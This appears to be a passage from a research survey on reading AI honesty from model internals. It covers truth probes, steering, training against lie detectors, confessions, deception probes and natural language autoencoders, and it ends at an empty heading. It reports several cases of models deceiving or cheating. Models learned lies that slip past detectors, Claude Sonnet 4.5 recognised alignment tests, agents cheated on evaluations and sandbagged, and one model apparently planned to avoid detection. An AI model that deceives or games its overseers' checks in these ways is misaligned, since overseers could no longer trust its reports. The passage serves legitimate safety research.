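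Other chess research suggests that human concepts may become harder to find in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, in an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probe accuracy was as high as 85% in early layers but typically 50–65% by layer 15. It fell by roughly 10 points when they tested the probes on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

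They concluded that the deeper layers "think" in an alien way. A simpler explanation is that a network close to choosing its move no longer needs a general description of the position. The same may have happened when probes read chess boards from last layers. The data were also limited. The most flexible probe, which read the activations for the whole position, did worse than the simple linear ones, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn from. Still, AlphaZero's games took up more dimensions than human games in two late layers, and Schut and colleagues searched those layers for new concepts.

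### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Without a direct test, some researchers rely on a general argument that a capable model's concepts will resemble ours. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that a wide range of learners will come to use certain concepts, such as "tree", because the world is structured so that these concepts summarise what matters about a thing from a distance. If he is right, translating a superhuman model's knowledge may be fairly easy.

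Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They argued that as models improve, their activations become more alike, even between an image model and a text model, because the models approach a shared representation of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

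One way to measure convergence between a vision model and a language model is to compare nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, researchers find the ten other pictures that the vision model places closest to it and the ten other captions that the language model places closest to its caption, then count how many match. Unrelated models would share about 10 in 1,023 neighbours, or 1%, by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the items.

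Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions in the activations. Researchers also often report only the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

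To correct for this, they shuffled which caption belonged to which picture 200 times and found the score *τ* that shuffled data rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(observed score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

or zero if the observed score is below *τ*. If *τ* is 0.4, for example, an observed score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17.

The study applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are overall, correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore agree more on which items are close together, but the study found little evidence that their overall layouts converge. The models also didn't agree on the distances between neighbours.

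Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove a trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

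*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers evidence against a stronger reading of the hypothesis. Language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 versus 0.612. Networks of similar design probably turn similar inputs into similar activations even with random weights, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean two models have learned the same thing about the world.

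Different models do seem to agree on which inputs are similar, but this is weak evidence that their concepts will translate easily into human ones. Two models may both place photographs of dogs near each other without having the same concept of a dog. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may agree because they have all copied human concepts. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games, and it appears to have both human concepts and some that people lack.

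Even if capable language models converged completely in their representations, an overseer couldn't tell from their agreement which direction represents truth. Every model might represent both "true" and "what most people think", and then any two models would agree on both directions.

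## Did internal evidence give honesty training a better target?

A probe could improve honesty training even if it works only on questions that people can check. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) points out that training on human ratings can reward false answers that people like. Suppose a model tells a customer that a product is safe, while a probe indicates that the model represents the claim as false. Training could aim to close the gap between what the model says and what it believes, whether or not the raters liked the answer.

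A model that says what it believes is honest but not necessarily accurate, because its beliefs may be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It asks a model a question neutrally, asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and checks whether the second answer contradicts the first. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

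### Do models contradict what they know?

Probes often answer questions slightly more accurately than the models they read, and some researchers took this as a sign that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that interpretation question by question. They compared the probability that a model gave the right answer with the probability from a linear probe trained on correct labels. They also tried a weighted average of the two. For GPT-J, the accuracies were:

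| Questions | Asking the model | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (school science) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

A probe can be more accurate than the model without the model hiding anything. Suppose the right answer is "no", the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the probe gives "no" 55%. The probe is scored as correct, but it barely favours the right answer. Liu and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong.

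Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were more common on CREAK, but the probe also made more errors there. The gain from averaging is also evidence against the model lying, because mixing lies into a probe's correct answers shouldn't improve them.

Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The probes were well calibrated, but they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models had seen none. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed by 1.7 on BoolQ. In a talk on this work, Casper (2023) reported the same pattern for probes trained with a consistency objective, and warned against preferring methods just because they use a model's internals.

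These were small models that nobody had trained to please raters or avoid a topic. The study shows that a probe's higher accuracy is weak evidence of a gap between a model's beliefs and its statements, but later models may still have such a gap.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence in models that Chinese developers train to censor certain political topics. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes correct ones, so they had the information.

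The researchers also trained a linear probe on pairs of conversations in which the assistant makes the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The user asks for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. The probe could help separate true from false replies on the censored topics, though its training data was unrelated to them. Casademunt and colleagues took this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

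Even so, a model may produce a correct answer without believing it. One of the most effective prompts ended with "Unbiased AI:", so the model may have been predicting what such a character would say. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also gives reason for caution, because probes that transferred well between several kinds of truth did poorly on lies told to please a user.

Models that researchers have trained to lie raise a similar problem. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have changed its belief, or learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their answers were supposed to contradict. They therefore built 13 models and used the models' written reasoning to check whether they held the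 hidden beliefs.

### Pushing activations towards truth

Early attempts to use a truth direction changed a model's activations as it answered, without changing its weights. Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello-GPT study, introduced inference-time intervention with colleagues in 2023. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the method. Li's team trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, then added a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs as the model wrote. Using the difference between the average activations for true and false answers as the direction worked much better than using directions found by logistic regression or CCS.

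Li's team scored answers to TruthfulQA by multiplying the percentage that were truthful by the percentage that were informative. A model that always replies "I have no comment" therefore scores zero, even though it never states a falsehood. For Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, the intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. There was a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which the researchers managed by adjusting the strength of the intervention. Newer methods can reduce this trade-off. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports an improvement of about 17% in the same score for Llama 3 8B, with over 96% of answers still informative.

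Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to broad concepts such as honesty. They instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, compared its activations in the two cases, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They could then track where the model's activations fell along this direction, or shift them towards honesty.

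Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes a conversation in which a model truthfully reported a grade of D-minus, but its honesty reading dipped when it stated the grade. The model had given "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3%, and the researchers concluded that it had considered lying. A model that was unsure what to write could produce the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues examined this kind of ambiguity.

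Steering can work well on tests of honesty under pressure. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known facts and facts given in the prompt, and smaller for less familiar scenarios such as questions about statistics.

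### The best detector may not be the best lever

Inference-time intervention had already shown that an accurate probe may supply a poor direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this systematically with a family of directions

*w* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ Δ*μ*

scaled to the same length. Here Δ*μ* is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ records how much the activations vary within each class. *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets how far the direction ignores that variation. When *λ* is small, the direction gives little weight to noisy numbers. When it is very large, the direction is simply the difference of averages.

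Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 in each of two numbers, so Δ*μ* = (2, 2). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. With *λ* = 0, the weights are 2/1 = 2 and 2/9 ≈ 0.22, so the detector relies almost entirely on the less noisy number. Pushing an activation in the direction of these weights hardly changes the second number, but both numbers have to change by the same amount to make a false statement's activation resemble a true one's.

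Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar split for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations in Llama 3.1 8B. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the pattern reversed, partly because of the data. Someone who wants to change a model's honesty therefore has to test the change directly, even if the probe detects lies well.

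Steering also can't supply a belief the model doesn't have. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", the models declined to answer 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been wrong and unsure, but only 2–5 points more often where they had been wrong and confident. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had sometimes given one without it.

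### Putting a lie detector into training

Steering has to run every time the model answers, while training could change the model itself. But training a model against a lie detector can make the detector less reliable, because the training may favour lies that the detector misses.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied when this happens. The researchers built 65,000 examples in which an assistant can either answer truthfully or contradict information in its instructions. In one, the instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. These scores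 represent the preferences of raters who favor a pleasing lie unless the detector prompts them to check more closely.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers of its own to each question and reinforces the ones that score best. Three of the resulting models illustrate the range of outcomes:

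| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models mostly lied once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Blind lying doesn't explain this. If the detector catches a share *c* of lies, a model that can't predict which ones will earn on average

2(1 − *c*) − *c* = 2 − 3*c*

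which beats the 1 point for telling the truth only if *c* is below one third. The models must have learned which lies would get through. DPO gives a model less chance to learn this, because it never tries out its own lies. It kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.

The third condition was a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO maximised

reward − *β* × (distance from the reference model)

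where the distance measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising *β* from 0 to 0.5 reduced deception from 95% to as little as 25%. This helps only if the reference model is fairly honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty of this kind, training on fixed answers, and a separate detector to check for evasion.

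These conditions may be hard to meet. The researchers doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, and they expect those models to find evasions from fewer examples. But detectors became more accurate in larger models. The experiment's lies all contradicted something in the prompt, so anyone who read the prompt could have labelled them.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct use of internal evidence, in which probes provide the only signal for honesty. A probe gives each token a score *z*, which is positive when the activation looks dishonest. Training reduces

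max(0, 1 + *z*)

averaged over the tokens. A score of 0.5 costs 1.5, a score of −0.4 costs 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. Another penalty keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. After every change to the model, the researchers also update the probes on its new activations for a fixed set of labelled examples.

Updating the probe during training matters. In parallel experiments on harmful requests, training against a fixed probe brought the penalty to zero while the model continued to comply. Updated probes did reduce harmful answers, but a probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying a good one, and the results were often odd. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

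The honesty experiment had fewer side effects. Training with updated probes raised the MASK score of Qwen3-14B from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the probe type, and the model kept its general abilities. The trained model challenged the premise when asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. New probes could still separate honest from dishonest examples almost perfectly. But the test had only 100 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about nine points, and the researchers chose checkpoints partly by their MASK scores, which tends to inflate the results. They compared their method with DPO on harmful requests but not on honesty.

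### Training models to own up

Other methods address the same gap without reading activations. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer and then, on request, a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. OpenAI researchers later compared this to an "anonymous tip line", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

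In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put the required count after each sentence, even when the sentence had a different number of words, then wrote in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. For example, it would also be 4.4% if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases and confessed to 78% of those (0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044).

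OpenAI's most informative experiment used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that describing what happened is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. This may not hold when the judge can't follow what the model did, which is the situation ELK describes.

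It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. The model already confessed quite well before the training, and OpenAI attributes almost all the remaining misses to confusion or to mistakes the model hadn't noticed. More thorough reports would raise the score even if the model had never tried to conceal anything. Confessions don't prevent bad behaviour, and OpenAI presents them as a way to reveal it.

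In November 2025, Anthropic compared internal and behavioural methods on 32 test models with different forms of dishonesty. According to the summary of the results in *AI safety at the frontier*, the models were honest 27% of the time at first. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised this to 52%, although the training data was unrelated to the tests. Adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. Steering with honesty directions did worse. For detecting lies, asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking a model fine-tuned for honesty gave 0.88. Truth probes did worse than both.

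Training a model to admit small errors can also make it more likely to disclose hidden objectives. In another 2025 study covered by *AI safety at the frontier*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting mistakes in simple factual answers. In four more complex tasks, the model then revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its hidden objectives, up from none before the training. It still pursued those objectives, because the training changed only what it reported. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, and found that they also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

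Casademunt and colleagues tested honesty techniques on models that nobody had built as test cases. Over ten replies to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the relevant facts before fine-tuning on general honesty data and 73% after. None of that data concerned the censored topics, so the model must already have had the information. Fine-tuning and some simple prompting methods were more reliable than the other techniques, including steering. But fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also helped, so part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship training.

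Behavioural detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to recognise their own lies in some of 12 kinds of situation. AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds used in training but only 0.70–0.75 on others. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no such training. The researchers suspect that their detectors learned the surface patterns of each situation. They also doubt some of their labels, because a model playing a company spokesperson may have different beliefs in that role.

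### Why behavioural methods are ahead

So far, behavioural methods have done more for honesty training than internal signals have. They did better when researchers tested both on the same models, and OpenAI has tried a behavioural method on a frontier model. The strongest results from internal signals are the gains on MASK from steering and from updated probes, but the researchers who trained against updated probes didn't compare that method with honesty fine-tuning.

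The internal findings supported the idea that a model can have correct information and assert something else. But researchers can use that distinction in training without a probe. MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, as do Hopkins and colleagues, and honesty fine-tuning teaches models to tell the truth where they would otherwise lie.

Asking a model neutrally fails if it tells the same lie everywhere, because its answers then never contradict each other. An internal signal would be most valuable in that case. But to fit a probe for such a lie, trainers would need labelled examples of other lies and some reason to expect that the direction found from those examples also detects this one.

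## The view that internal readings are one fallible check, and its record

A probe too unreliable to use as a training target may still catch some lies that other checks miss. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued for this more modest use of model internals in May 2025. He had once thought interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but by then he doubted it would provide them.

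Nanda no longer accepted the argument that a capable, deceptive AI can tell its overseers whatever they want to hear but would find its own computation much harder to fake, so overseers have to look inside. He agreed that outputs can mislead, but objected that people held tests of behaviour to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one. He used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he didn't expect either approach to reach that for AI far more capable than people.

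Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools, which miss some features and misdescribe others. Researchers also have no known correct account of a network's computation to check the tools' results against. Networks seem to combine tidy structure with many rare, odd special cases, as Othello-GPT does. Nanda guessed that a capability as important as deception would belong to the tidy structure, but he wasn't sure. A very capable AI might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools fail.

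### Alarms and silence

Showing that a model is not deceptive is especially hard, because researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have overlooked one. Nanda asked whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could stop worrying.

To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive and a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of honest models.

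| Share of deceptive models the detector catches | Chance of deception after an alarm | Chance of deception after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |

An alarm from a deception detector is worth investigating even if the detector is poor. When it raises no alarm, that is reassuring only if the detector catches most deceptive models, and nobody can measure how many it catches for a form of deception they have never seen.

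One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations covered only tiny parts of models and accounted for no more than 20–50% of those parts.

Nanda therefore recommended several imperfect checks in layers. A cheap probe could run all the time and call in a more expensive test when it fires, such as a second language model that reads the first one's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). How much the second check adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

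P(both miss) = P(probe misses) × P(reader misses, given that the probe missed)

If the probe misses 20% of lies, the reader misses 30%, and the misses are unrelated, 6% of lies get past both, but that rises to 20% if the reader misses every lie that the probe misses. An internal signal can therefore be worth having even if it is less accurate than the other checks, provided its errors differ from theirs. Nanda thought that reading the chain of thought was probably the easier place to start. A critic who otherwise agreed with him doubted that this check would keep working, because the AI systems that most need watching may reason in a form nobody can read.

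### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Each project would aim for an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and measure progress with a "proxy task" that researchers can score on today's models. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. The team would begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and invent new ones only when those failed.

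The team gave two main reasons. It was disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including its own, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents over long chains of reasoning. Models had also started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and cheating on tests. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It described ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as useless. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said more bluntly that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

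Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which occupied the team for much of 2024. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions *d* from a large dictionary,

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where most of the strengths *f* are zero. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many directions. Researchers hoped each direction would correspond to one recognisable concept, so they could read any activation as a short list of concepts.

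For months, the team judged its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they traded off sparsity against reconstruction error. It couldn't tell what a lower but still substantial error meant for understanding a model. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. The team cut back its work on SAEs, though it still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as models' representations of whether they know facts about a given person or thing. It concluded that a dataset built for the purpose works better when researchers already know what they want to find.

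Someone who relies on the labels of SAE features to detect lies can miss them. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) put 38 language models in a situation where deception helped them reach a goal, and models from every family lied. In the models for which SAEs were available, features automatically labelled as "deception" were rarely active during the lies, and steering with more than 100 such features failed to prevent lying. On a separate test about insider trading, the overall activation pattern across unlabelled features did distinguish deceptive from compliant answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

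Methods can also make the opposite error and find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, SAEs and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

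### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Google DeepMind introduced its new approach with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction for evaluation awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from SAEs did no better than this simple one, despite years of work on SAEs. Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given as his team announced that pivot, uses this result to argue for trying simple methods first.

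Intervening on the activations showed that the perfect test scores were nearly worthless, which behaviour alone couldn't have shown. But 8% isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The edit only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. The edit might also have caused some of the bad behaviour by disturbing the model in other ways, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same length gives some idea of how much effect disturbance alone can have.

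### Deception probes outside their training data

Truth probes are meant to detect false statements. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then supply the same true fact as its reply in both cases, but use only the activations from before the last five tokens, for example up to "The blue whale is the", when the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They train a linear probe to tell from these activations which instruction the model received.

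Apollo trained its probe on data containing only simple facts, yet the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on much richer tests, including one in which a model conceals insider trading and another in which it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Bajwa and Poesio report that, of the methods Apollo compared, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from conversations unrelated to deception. But the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and in later tests such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

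Natarajan and colleagues applied the default recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. They also trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The last column below gives the best result from these probes on each dataset.

| Test | Default probe (AUROC) | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
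| A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On lies told under pressure, the default probe was worse than chance. The specialised probes' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each one by its result on the test itself. When they instead used separate examples to choose one probe for all ten datasets, its average score was 0.721.

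Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained enough information to detect the lies in most of them. But the probes failed to generalise from one kind of lie to another. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. That is sensible advice for threats an organisation has thought of, but it leaves the organisation exposed to others.

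### Bigger datasets and identical denials

Another answer to poor transfer is to train on far more kinds of lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half contain what they call a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes to be false. In most of the training examples, the conversation itself shows what the model should believe, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. The researchers also replaced the linear probe with more complex ones, including a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once.

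The researchers tested the probes on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied each possible answer in turn. If the probe gave "No" a falsehood score of 0.9 and "Yes" a score of 0.2, the step scored 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This method resembles CCS's use of contrast pairs, except that the probe learned from labels.

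| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best monitor that reads only the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios, 700 runs) | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena (628 tasks, 3,140 runs) | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The gain in accuracy is small, but the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run. The comparison left out monitors that read the agent's chain of thought, since the researchers wanted a method that works without it. It also left out some leading commercial models, which refused too many of the requests. The agents were instructed to misbehave, which may look different inside a model from uninstructed misbehaviour. In BashArena's long runs, the probes gave false alarms unless the question mentioned a hidden side task, so the overseer had to know roughly what to ask about.

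Another experiment bears more directly on belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. One denial was therefore a lie, but no reader of the transcript could tell which. The transformer probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney had found probes ineffective in this setting. The result is strong evidence that activations can reveal something the text does not, though the probe may have detected the active goal rather than the model's belief that its denial was false.

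Even these error rates would make the probe hard to use alone. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 answers the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and flag 2,997 honest answers, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. It would still be very useful as a first filter, because a slower check would then have to cover only about 3,100 answers instead of 100,000. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe for detecting high-stakes conversations that rivalled fine-tuned language models while using as little as a millionth of the computing.

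Companies are developing similar monitors for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this cheating and that probes detect it in real time. It opens with an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to work out how to cheat on an evaluation.

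### Translating activations into text

A probe answers only the question its trainers had in mind. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns an activation into a written description, so that researchers can find things they didn't think to ask about. It uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The first copy, which stays unchanged, reads some text, and researchers record one of its activations, *h*.
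2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* and writes a short explanation.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and produces a new activation, *h*′.

Training compares *h*′ with *h* and adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce the reconstruction error, in essence

error = ‖*h* − *h*′‖²

At first the explanations are uninformative and *h*′ is far from *h*. As training goes on, the verbalizer has to put more of what *h* contains into words, because the reconstructor works only from the explanation. The training doesn't require anyone to label activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the explanations mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word.

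This training doesn't require the text to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "it is raining" whenever the model suspected a test, and the reconstructor learned to turn "it is raining" back into the activation for suspicion. The error would be just as low as if the text had mentioned the suspicion. The verbalizer could also leave out anything in the activation that is hard to put into words, and the error would rise only slightly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable explanations, but they found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. The verbalizer and reconstructor both start out as ordinary language models, which presumably keeps words close to their usual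 meanings.

The explanations contain errors. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't include it. Researchers can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them with other methods.

Anthropic used the method to estimate how often Claude suspects a test without mentioning it. The explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. This low figure is a useful control, since a verbalizer that invented suspicion at random would have done so there too. But the verbalizer is itself a language model, so if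 an activation shows that a situation looks contrived, the verbalizer might conclude that it is a test even if the original model had not.

A test with a known answer better shows how reliable the method is. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. AI agents then investigated the model and had to name the motivation. Without access to its training data, they succeeded 12–15% of the time with the text explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

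The explanations made success at least four times as likely, but the agents still failed in more than five cases out of six. The explanations are therefore good enough to generate leads but far too weak to clear a model of suspicion. Anthropic has used them for leads in its pre-release audits. They suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, which had cheated on a training task, was thinking about how to avoid detection. They also helped Anthropic trace an early Opus 4.6's tendency to answer English questions in other languages to particular training data.

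### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

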